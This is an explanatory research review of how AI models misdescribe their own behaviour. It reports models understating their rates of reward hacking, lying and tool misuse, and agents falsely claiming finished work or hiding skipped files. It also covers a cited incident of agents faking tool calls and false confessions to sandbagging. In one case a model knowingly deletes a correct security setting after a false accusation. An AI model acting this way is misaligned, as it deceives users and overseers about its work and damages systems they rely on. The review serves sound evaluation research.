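On the six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general (95% confidence interval: 11 to 19 points). When models could see the exact test questions, the gap was 9 points.

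These gaps might arise because models give lower numbers whenever a question is about themselves, whatever the behaviour. In that case, models should also have reported lower exam accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general, but they reported accuracy 7 points higher. On DiscrimEval, where neither direction sounds better, the difference was only 3 points, and it disappeared when the models saw the exact questions. So the answers moved down for discreditable behaviour, up for creditable behaviour and hardly at all for the neutral measure, as the equation predicts for a desirability shift. The evidence for the upward move is fairly thin, because it comes from a single evaluation and the difference shrank to 2 points when the models saw the exact questions.

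Models that rate themselves more favourably than AI agents in general do not always rate themselves too favourably. On reward hacking, models put the rate for AI agents in general 31 points too high and their own only 2 points too low. The shift between these two estimates was the largest of the six, but the models' average answer about themselves was nearly correct. On MASK, models that saw the exact test material overestimated how often they would lie by 15 points and how often AI agents in general would lie by 28, so they described themselves as more honest than other systems but less honest than they actually were.

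Models also understate harmful behaviour when asked about AI agents in general, though by less than when asked about themselves. With the six harmful evaluations weighted equally, the average error was about −22 points for self-reports and −7 for AI agents in general. The second figure is small partly because a large overestimate on reward hacking offsets underestimates on other evaluations. Without reward hacking, the averages are about −26 and −14, so more than half of the understatement remains when the question is about AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, 35 of the 42 points remain. A developer who asked about "a capable AI agent" instead of "you" would get a less biased answer, but still one that was much too reassuring about the misuse of tools.

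In the earlier example, a model with better information about itself could seem to rate itself above its peers without being biased. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether such information explained the gap between the ratings. If it did, the gap should be widest in the conditions where the model really behaved better than the others. They correlated the size of the gap with the model's actual advantage in four versions of the experiment. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero. Models are therefore unlikely to have used specific knowledge of where they differ from others, although a model might still know that it behaves better overall.

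A model's answer also depends on whether the question is about itself or about AI agents in general. The published questions about agents in general had an extra introduction and asked about 100 agents in the same situation, so Blandfort and Pawar ran a version that changed only the subject of the final question. In that version, 72% of the answers were exactly zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when it was about a generic agent. A model asked about itself would state a policy in its explanation ("I would not"), while the same model asked about a typical assistant would reason that such assistants give a lot of weight to a confident user, and predict that the assistant would give in 100% of the time.

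Models may treat "would you?" as a question about how they are supposed to act rather than as a request for a forecast. People do this too. Someone asked whether they would read a friend's private messages will usually say no without estimating a percentage. Such an answer still misleads a developer who takes it as a forecast. But the contrast between the two subjects can't show on its own whether the model answered a different question or changed its estimate because the truth sounded bad.

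### Were the models holding something back?

If a model had the information but avoided admitting to bad behaviour, a less incriminating question might bring it out. Survey researchers use list experiments for this. They show one group a list of harmless behaviours and ask each person how many they have done, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive behaviour. If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.3, about 30% have done the sensitive thing, although no individual has admitted to it.

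Blandfort and Pawar tried this technique with the six smaller models on four evaluations: sycophancy, reward hacking, the airline test and PropensityBench. It used about half of all the model calls they made for predictions. The recovered rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10), so letting models answer with a count didn't reveal hidden self-knowledge. This is evidence against the idea that models know their rates and conceal them only when an answer would be an open admission. It is weaker evidence about models that give the better-sounding answer out of habit, because that habit could affect the count as well. The technique also assumes that respondents can work out their own answer to every item on the list, which is in doubt here.

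Models did better when asked which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave in than when asked for a rate. The average correlation was +0.22, against +0.04 for direct self-reports. The gain was clear on PropensityBench, where the direct answers were all zero and the comparisons reached a correlation of +0.21. The models therefore had usable knowledge that their direct answers didn't show. But it was probably knowledge of AI systems in general, since the question about a generic agent did at least as well on PropensityBench, with a correlation of +0.26. Comparisons may also be easier to make than percentage estimates. When the models had the exact test questions, comparing situations (+0.22) was no better than estimating rates (+0.24).

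Changing the tone of the question occasionally got a model to stop denying misuse. When the question used slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick admitted to some misuse in 9 of 23 PropensityBench conditions, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at +0.47. Given the same prompt, some of the other models kept answering zero, and the rest gave answers with no useful relation to their behaviour. Promises of anonymity made no difference. Llama 4 Maverick may well have had some knowledge of its behaviour that ordinary questions suppressed, but Blandfort and Pawar found no method that worked across the models.

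In a further test, each of the six smaller models answered questions about all six by name. On PropensityBench, they denied misuse by every named model, including those from competing companies. Protecting its own reputation would not explain why a model denies misconduct by a competitor's model. A trained habit of denying serious misconduct by any named assistant fits better, and so does a shared belief that such assistants behave well. The denial isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 4 gave rates above zero when it answered the same kind of question about the six models. However, its answers fitted other models about as well as the one in the question.

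### Larger models

Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones at describing their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two groups on DiscrimEval and the three exam-based tests, leaving out the agent tests because some of the larger models hardly ever misbehaved in them, so there was nothing to predict. The correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher for the larger models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When shown the exact questions, the larger models reached +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32. The intervals are wide enough that the larger models could still be modestly better.

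Where the larger models predicted better, they seemed to understand better how AI assistants behave, because their answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Reasoning before answering helped two of the three with the exact questions, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. These comparisons all concern accuracy, so they don't show whether the favourable shift grows or shrinks as models improve.

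### How firm is the finding?

Blandfort and Pawar predicted before the final scoring that the average error of the self-reports would be zero or negative on every evaluation, and it was. Their comparison between "you" and AI agents in general is weaker evidence, because they added it after seeing the test results, and they call it descriptive. The size of the effect and its consistency across six harmful behaviours make a fluke unlikely, but an independent team should repeat the comparison and include desirable behaviours besides exam accuracy.

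The cause of the errors is less certain than their direction. Blandfort and Pawar write that their attempts to change the models' incentives "cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting". A model that consistently hid what it knew, in counts and comparisons as well as direct answers, could produce the same results as one that knew nothing. Some models may also have recognised the agent scenarios as tests and behaved unusually well, in which case their measured rates would be too low and the true errors larger than the table shows. Still, a lack of specific information most easily explains the results as a whole, because even when shown the exact questions, the models predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other.

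### Inaccuracy without a direction

Two other studies from 2026 also found that models describe themselves poorly. Neither can show whether the descriptions are too favourable.

Most earlier researchers had given models personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between their answers and their behaviour might only mean that human traits don't suit AI systems. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things that AI assistants do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests from the same models. Three language models rated all the replies for the same traits,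 and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

The questionnaire was very consistent, but it hardly predicted the ratings. Across the five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. The raters did detect differences between the models, since the human and AI ratings had an average correlation of .51. People agreed most about guardedness, yet its correlation with self-description was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, whereas people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was higher for verbosity (.40), but the models' self-descriptions barely predicted how many words they wrote (.12).

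The self-descriptions of responsiveness agreed much better with AI judges' ratings (.53) than with people's (.18). The sample is small, and Contreras treats this result as suggestive. If it holds up, a developer who checked self-reports only against AI judges could trust the self-reports too much.

None of this reveals a favourable bias, because Contreras compared each model with the average of all 25. If every model had rated itself one point too responsive on a five-point scale, the average would also have risen by one point, and the comparison would have been the same. For some traits, it isn't obvious which answer is flattering, because a guarded assistant may be careful or unhelpful.

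Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared models' self-reports with the advice they gave. The researchers rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as statements about advice, such as a recommendation that people should plan for the future, and models rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then turned the statements into more than 2,200 realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, and asked 25 models to recommend an action, 20 times per dilemma. They compared self-reports with recommendations only on dilemmas that divided human respondents, because a model that generally favours caution might reasonably recommend a quick decision when nearly everyone agrees on it.

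The study shows that the models' self-ratings only weakly tracked the advice they gave. The models that rated themselves highest on a trait were often not the ones that showed it most, and within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less of the matching advice. The result for impulsiveness also looks like flattery, but the study can't confirm this. Every model placed itself in the lower half of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. However, a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive recommendations, so we can't subtract one from the other to find the size or direction of the error. The percentage also depends on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive option in each dilemma.

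### Personality surveys and the wish to look good

An earlier experiment with a standard personality survey popularised the idea that language models give socially desirable answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People generally consider it desirable to score high on the first four and low on neuroticism. The researchers varied how many questions the model saw at once, from one to 20, and started a new conversation for each batch.

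GPT-4's answers became more desirable as the batches grew. When the batch size rose from one to 20, its average score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. When the batch size rose from one to ten, the change was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Newer and larger models tended to shift more.

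Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to recognise a personality test. After seeing five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify their source more than 90% of the time. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, its answers became more desirable even with one question at a time. This second result is better evidence for the explanation, because a longer batch also gives a model more context, which could change its answers for other reasons.

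A tendency to agree with any statement could also raise most of the scores. To check this, the researchers reworded every item in the negative, so that agreement would lower the score. The shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations. Agreement may therefore explain part of the effect but not all of it.

The experiment shows that answers depend on the survey conditions. It doesn't show that the more desirable answers are wrong, because Salecha and colleagues didn't measure how conscientiously or anxiously the models behaved. GPT-4 scored 3.25 when it saw one question at a time and 4.20 later, and either score could be closer to the truth. If GPT-4 works carefully, the shift towards the desirable end could have made its score more accurate. The researchers recommend checking surveys against behavioural data.

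Later researchers have mostly taken the experiment as a warning about questionnaires. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites it as a reason to think that such surveys partly measure a tendency to give socially desirable answers instead of stable traits, and *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* examines the same question in health surveys. More recent models still score towards the desirable end on most traits. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, while people averaged 3.55 and 3.04. It scored 3.10 for extraversion, slightly below the human average of 3.18, whereas the older GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 3.78. GPT-5's high score for conscientiousness may be an exaggeration or a fair description, because human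 averages don't show what a model's true score should be.

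## Do AI agents exaggerate the work they have done?

AI agents often overclaim, meaning they report more work or success than the record shows. In studies that also checked for underclaiming, several well-known models claimed success on most of the tasks they had failed and rarely overlooked a success, though one model mostly did the reverse. Most published figures come from research that looked only for overclaims. These figures show that false claims are common, but can't show on their own that agents overclaim more than they underclaim.

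### Agents that say they read everything

OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, checking the settings of a cloud system, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so a lack of room doesn't explain why those models skipped files.

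The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the tool log. Listing file names or compiling a file without displaying it therefore didn't count. They included anything a subagent read.

Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had disclosed that it hadn't read them.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
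|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | – |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Agents therefore left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and misled the user in 80.4% of those. Opus classified each incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, though eight verdicts from one model could share a mistake. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or just hadn't mentioned the unopened files. Both count as misleading the user, so these disagreements don't affect the 80.4%.

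Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files in the security audit, said it had read the full source code, and missed all four flaws that the researchers had planted. The omissions were subtler. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. The instructions had asked every agent to explain the scope of its review, so the agents that did not disclose what they had skipped left out information the user had requested.

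The ranking of the models depends on whether failing to mention incomplete work counts as misreporting. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But in another 65.9%, Grok didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Opus never did this, so Grok misled users more often overall, in 75.7% of its incomplete runs.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. One would expect this from a default answer, which hardly depends on the true value. But some agents described their coverage precisely. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, said how many came from each folder, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

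The false claims also hid failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted flaws, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but they had told their users not to rely on the review. Their rate was higher partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the flaws were hardest to find.

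These rates are probably higher than those in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues built large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Logs can also be unreliable for checking agents' reports if the agents tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident.

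AI companies have started to look for overclaiming in their own models. Smyth and colleagues see overclaiming as a case of what the researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls "apparent success" seeking. They report that Anthropic now scores false completion claims in the system cards (safety reports) for its Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on a subagent's claims without checking them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. These categories cover only exaggerated claims, so they would miss an agent that finished a job and said it hadn't.

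### Reports from real software projects

OverclaimBench used tasks designed by researchers, whereas Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents on public projects, collected in SWE-chat. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they sampled 435 work reports and compared each one with the record of the work before it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

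Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes further than the agent's evidence. If an agent says it has fixed a bug after an inadequate test, the claim is unfaithful even if the fix works. The accuracy figures they publish for an automatic detector imply that about one in five of the 2,356 individual claims in its test was unfaithful. They don't break down these claims, or the 162 reports, by whether the errors overstated or understated the agent's work.

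The figures on direction come from a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt.

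The other claims misreported an observation, credited work or evidence to the wrong thing, or gave a faulty technical explanation. These errors don't always flatter the agent. One agent added four items to a list of six unfinished jobs and reported that there were now 14. This looks like a plain mistake, since overstating the number of unfinished jobs wouldn't make the agent look better.

### Customer service and personal apps

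In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer it has processed a refund when the database contains no refund. He used 9,876 simulated conversations from τ²-bench, the benchmark that also supplied the airline tests in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. In these conversations, agents built on eight models handled requests about flights, retail orders and phone service, and they failed in 1,730 of them.

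Advani labelled each failure by searching the agent's closing message for phrases that claim success or admit failure. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. Agents falsely claimed success in 616 failures (35.6%) and were honest in 753 (43.5%), counting handoffs to a human as honest. The other 361 closing messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Honest endings were therefore more common than false claims, unlike in OverclaimBench, where misleading reports outnumbered admissions by about four to one.

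The rate varied between models and settings. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking that it had. Agents claimed success in 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail tasks and only 3% in phone service tasks. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. That may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that there was only one such setting, with 15 false successes.

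Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps such as email, music and payments. AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop, so researchers don't need to interpret their wording. Among failed runs with a recorded status, agents recorded "success" in 1,425 and "fail" in 454, so 75.8% of the recorded statuses were false. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" every time they stopped. All the errors of such a design are overclaims, but they don't show what the model knew or preferred.

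Agents made false claims more often after failing easy tasks (88.2%) than after failing the hardest ones (70.1%). This could happen if agents guess the outcome from the task's difficulty, because success is a more reasonable guess when the task is easy.

Advani also asked other language models to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and false claims of success misled them. Given two failed conversations, one with a false claim of success and one with an honest ending, a judge rated the one with the false claim as more likely to have failed only 18% to 30% of the time, depending on the judge and the instructions. A judge that ignored the wording would have done so about 50% of the time. Developers who use a second model to check an agent's claims may therefore accept false ones.

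### Why the number of overclaims can mislead

The number of errors in each direction depends on the mix of finished and unfinished tasks. In the earlier example, an agent misstated the outcomes of a random 10% of its 100 tasks. It overclaimed eight times and underclaimed twice because 80 of the tasks were unfinished. If 80 had been finished instead, it would have overclaimed twice and underclaimed eight times.

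| Tasks | Chance of misreporting an unfinished task | Chance of misreporting a finished task | Overclaims | Underclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 unfinished, 20 finished | 10% | 10% | 8 | 2 |
| 20 unfinished, 80 finished | 10% | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| 20 unfinished, 80 finished | 40% | 10% | 8 | 8 |

The agent in the bottom row is four times as likely to misreport an unfinished task as a finished one, but it makes the same number of errors in each direction. Equal counts can thus conceal a strong lean, just as unequal counts can suggest one that doesn't exist. In general, the ratio of overclaims to underclaims is:

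overclaims ÷ underclaims = (unfinished ÷ finished) × (o ÷ u)

Here o is the share of unfinished tasks that the agent reports as finished, and u is the share of finished tasks that it reports as unfinished. To find out whether an agent exaggerates its work more than it understates it, or the reverse, we need to compare o with u, so someone has to check the reports on finished tasks as well as unfinished ones.

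OverclaimBench measures how often agents falsely claim to have completed a review (o), but not how often they complete one and wrongly say they skipped files (u). Smyth and colleagues labelled the 366 complete reviews automatically and didn't check whether any of those agents wrongly said they had skipped files. If u equalled o, about 193 of the 366 would have contained a false admission. That seems unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

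Advani likewise classified the closing messages of failed conversations only. The agents succeeded in 8,146 conversations. If they had misreported those at the same 35.6% rate, about 2,900 would have ended with a false admission of failure, nearly five times the number of false successes. Someone would very likely have noticed if agents wrongly reported failure in a third of their successful conversations, so o is probably well above u.

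Even then, the difference may come from the information the agents had. An agent that issues a refund usually receives a confirmation that it can repeat to the customer. An agent that changes the wrong booking may also receive a confirmation, with no sign that anything has gone wrong. An agent with no preference for good news could therefore still overlook failures more often than successes.

A remedy can also lower the overall rate of false claims by reducing the number of incomplete tasks. In the earlier subagent experiment by Smyth and colleagues, which covered six models and 1,200 runs, agents made an explicit false claim in 34.5% of all runs without subagents and 16.3% with them. Most of that drop came from the fall in incomplete reviews, from 342 to 195. Among incomplete reviews, the share with an explicit false claim fell only from 60.5% to 50.3%. If that share hadn't fallen at all,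 the overall figure would still have dropped to about 20%. With subagents, the agents were also more likely to say nothing about the unfinished work, so the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Collecting cases from user complaints creates a different problem, because users are more likely to report overclaims than underclaims. Suppose an agent makes ten of each. Users challenge five overclaims because the program crashes, but only one underclaim, because few people complain when software works better than the agent said. A researcher who studies the complaints will find that five of the six errors are overclaims. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours errors that users notice and agents admit, which could distort the 69.3% figure. They also have no category for understated work.

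Yang and colleagues suggest a better test, in which evaluators would see three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one over-hedged. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should get full credit for its reporting. If evaluators penalised only false claims, an agent could get a perfect score by leaving out anything uncertain, including work it had done.

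### Agents that miss their own successes

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) recorded mistakes in both directions. The researchers gave models 1,000 tasks in a simulated house, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agent saw only the current view from its camera and was not told whether its actions worked. It had a limited number of steps and was supposed to end each task with a report, such as "success" or "fail". The researchers compared each report with the true state of the house and counted it as false if the two disagreed. If the agent ran out of steps without reporting, they counted that as no report.

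In 125 of the tasks, the agent only has to report the state of an object, such as whether a lamp is on. For the other 875, we can estimate both error rates for some models from the published percentages. The published totals for false reports include the 125 object-state tasks, so the last column gives only the lowest or highest possible number.

| Model | Goals reached but not correctly reported | Goals missed but falsely reported |
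|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 160 (4%) | At least 625 of 715 (87%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 of 176 (11%) | At least 486 of 699 (70%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 458 (2%) | At least 227 of 417 (54%) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 186 of 291 (64%) | At most 165 of 584 (28%) |

The mix of tasks can't explain these differences, because each percentage uses its own total. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all leaned heavily towards claiming success. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, leaned the other way. It reached the required state in 399 of the 1,000 tasks, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without sending a report, mostly because it kept moving around the house.

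InternVL wasn't really understating its work, though. It never reported failure in those 201 tasks, and it was silent even more often when it hadn't achieved the required state (460 of 601 tasks). It may have been bad at recognising when to stop. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that agents can overlook success as well as failure, but include few clear cases of an agent describing its finished work as unfinished.

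The object-state tasks show how often models make mistakes when neither answer is more flattering, since "on" sounds no better than "off". When the object was in view, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to give the correct state in 35 of 92 cases (38%) and GPT-5.4 in 26 of 116 (22%). Each model's error rate falls between its low rate on reached goals and its high rate on missed ones, as we would expect if a bias towards reporting success were added to random error. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and some of the wrong answers may only have used the wrong label. RoboBrain2.5-4B, for instance, got all of these tasks wrong because it reported "success" or "fail" instead of the object's state.

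Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The models may have misread the situation, or they may have used "success" as a standard way to end the task. Chen and colleagues say their method can't separate the two explanations.

In another test, the agents were told when an object was too far away or something was blocking their path. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, so poor information probably caused some of them. But its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting anything. GPT-5.4's rate of false reports fell by only 3.6 points. The extra information evidently didn't teach either model to recognise when it had finished.

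### An agent that always says "done"

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent, which ran on the model qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of the failures and mentioned no obstacle in 61 of those. In the other seven failures, the agent ran out of steps six times and was stopped by a content filter once. It could have declared failure at any point, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

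The agent's claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, but it succeeded in 80.3% of all tasks, so someone who knew only that rate could judge a given task almost as well without reading the agent's report. The agent claimed success in 92% of the tasks it solved and 90% of those it failed. In psychologists' terms, it had almost no sensitivity to failure and a very lenient criterion for saying "done".

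The agent made no success claim in 23 of the tasks it solved, but it probably wasn't understating its work. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct solution is to refuse them. Before starting work, the agent ran a separate check that correctly refused 20 such tasks, which may account for most of the 23. If so, the agent claimed success in nearly every feasible task it solved. Its false claims also weren't mainly about work that was almost complete. Kumar and colleagues count any score below 99% as a failure, but their averages imply a mean score below 20% for the failed runs.

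An agent could produce this lopsided pattern without any wish to look good. If it knows that it usually succeeds but has no idea how a particular task went, its best guess is always "success". With 290 successes in 361 tasks, that guess would be wrong about 20% of the time, and every error would be an overclaim.

But the agent's own reasoning suggests that it had some idea it was failing. During one failed task it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported that it was done. In another it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that it was done. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning for similar phrases and found them in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which gave the phrases more chances to appear, but their rate per step also predicted failure. In a random pair of one failed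 and one successful run, the failed run had the higher rate about 76% of the time. Such phrases don't prove failure, since agents often recover from trouble, but an agent that made good use of them would have admitted failure at least occasionally.

For agents that fail most of their tasks, the best single guess about any run is "failure". Kumar and colleagues also report results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller agent that solved 32.1% of the same tasks. Its success claims were correct 44.9% of the time, which is higher than its success rate, so they carried some information. It solved about 116 tasks, so at that level of accuracy it made at most about 258 success claims, and at least 100 of its runs ended without one. Even so, more than half of its success claims were false, and it would have made fewer mistakes if it had reported failure each time instead.

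The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4 in Chen and colleagues' simulated house. It made at least 625 false reports about goals it had missed. If it had reported failure every time, it would have been wrong only about the 160 goals it reached. A lack of information combined with a sensible guess can explain why the desktop agent always reported "done", but it can't explain why models that usually fail claim success so often. These models may assume by default that agents perform much better than they do, or they may have favoured the report of success because it sounded better.

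## When do models make themselves look worse than they are?

Models sometimes confess to faults they don't have, accept blame for correct work or underrate their abilities. These errors show that models don't always flatter themselves. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that models lean towards whatever answer sounds best to the person asking, since a suspicious user may prefer a confession to a denial.

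### Confessing to hidden behaviours

Llama-3.3-70B, which predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, also reports faults that it probably doesn't have. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained Qwen models to behave in hidden ways and deny it, so that they could test lie detectors on them. They also asked ordinary models, without this training, about four of these traits: making up citations on AI safety, dodging requests that could increase animal suffering, uncritically praising the work of apparent Anthropic researchers, and self-promotion. They asked 40 direct questions about each trait, such as whether the model deliberately makes up citations.

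| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up citations | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Self-promotion | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Llama confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each trait, and the Qwen models on 0% to 2.5%. Cooney and colleagues call these confessions false because nobody had trained the models to have the traits, not because tests of the models' behavior had ruled them out. Ordinary language models sometimes make up citations, so a few of the confessions could be partly true. Llama confessed just as often to giving Anthropic researchers special treatment, which is less plausible.

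Noise could produce errors like these, because when the right answer to every question is "no", every mistake is a false admission. To separate noise from a tendency to say yes, we also need questions to which "yes" is correct, and another list in the same study includes some. Llama wrongly answered yes to four of the 15 questions about discreditable goals or training, and correctly answered yes to all six about creditable ones, such as whether it had learned to refuse harmful requests, so it erred only by agreeing. The sample is small, though, and a model with a random 4-in-15 chance of getting each question wrong would still answer all six correctly about 16% of the time. If Llama tended to understate its merits, it would presumably have denied some of its good qualities, so that explanation fits less well.

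The models' answers contradict each other, so they are unlikely to come from specific self-knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B said that it had "a hidden objective" but not "a secret objective". The smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six of 11 questions about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In separate answers, it agreed that it sandbagged only on a coding benchmark, only on certain hacking exercises, only on a set of maths problems, and on all tasks. The published scoring implies that it also agreed that it always tries its best. Both models denied being trained to attack humanity, so neither agreed with everything. Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made no false confessions on this list.

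### Accepting blame for correct work

A model that abandons a correct answer when a user challenges it is in effect admitting to a mistake it didn't make. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", though some of these changes may be ordinary variation. When the user asserted something false, models reversed a correct judgment 13% to 27.5% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so 18% of the time.

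Ignorance of the subject doesn't explain such reversals well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counted only questions that a model answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the options. Llama-3.1-8B still abandoned its correct answer on more than a third of them when the user disagreed without giving an argument. Mistral-7B did so on 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B on 0.8%, so even fairly small models can stick to correct answers.

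Agents can do more damage than chatbots when they accept a false accusation, because they may change work that was right. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks to measure this. In each one, someone or something blamed correct work for a later problem. The agent could find the reasons for the existing work in its files, but the deciding fact was on a system it couldn't reach. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. The setting was correct, but the proof was only on the certificate provider's dashboard. Mao and colleagues think the agent should keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

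The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model work with files and tools. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged from the full record whether the agent had accepted at least some of the blame, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked. They measured damage separately by replaying later events, such as visits to the website, and counted a run as damaging if any of these events failed.

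| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged the correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The two Claude models damaged the work more often than they accepted blame for it, so an agent's words can understate how far it has given in. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that deleting the certificate setting would disable the website's secure connections, then deleted the setting anyway.

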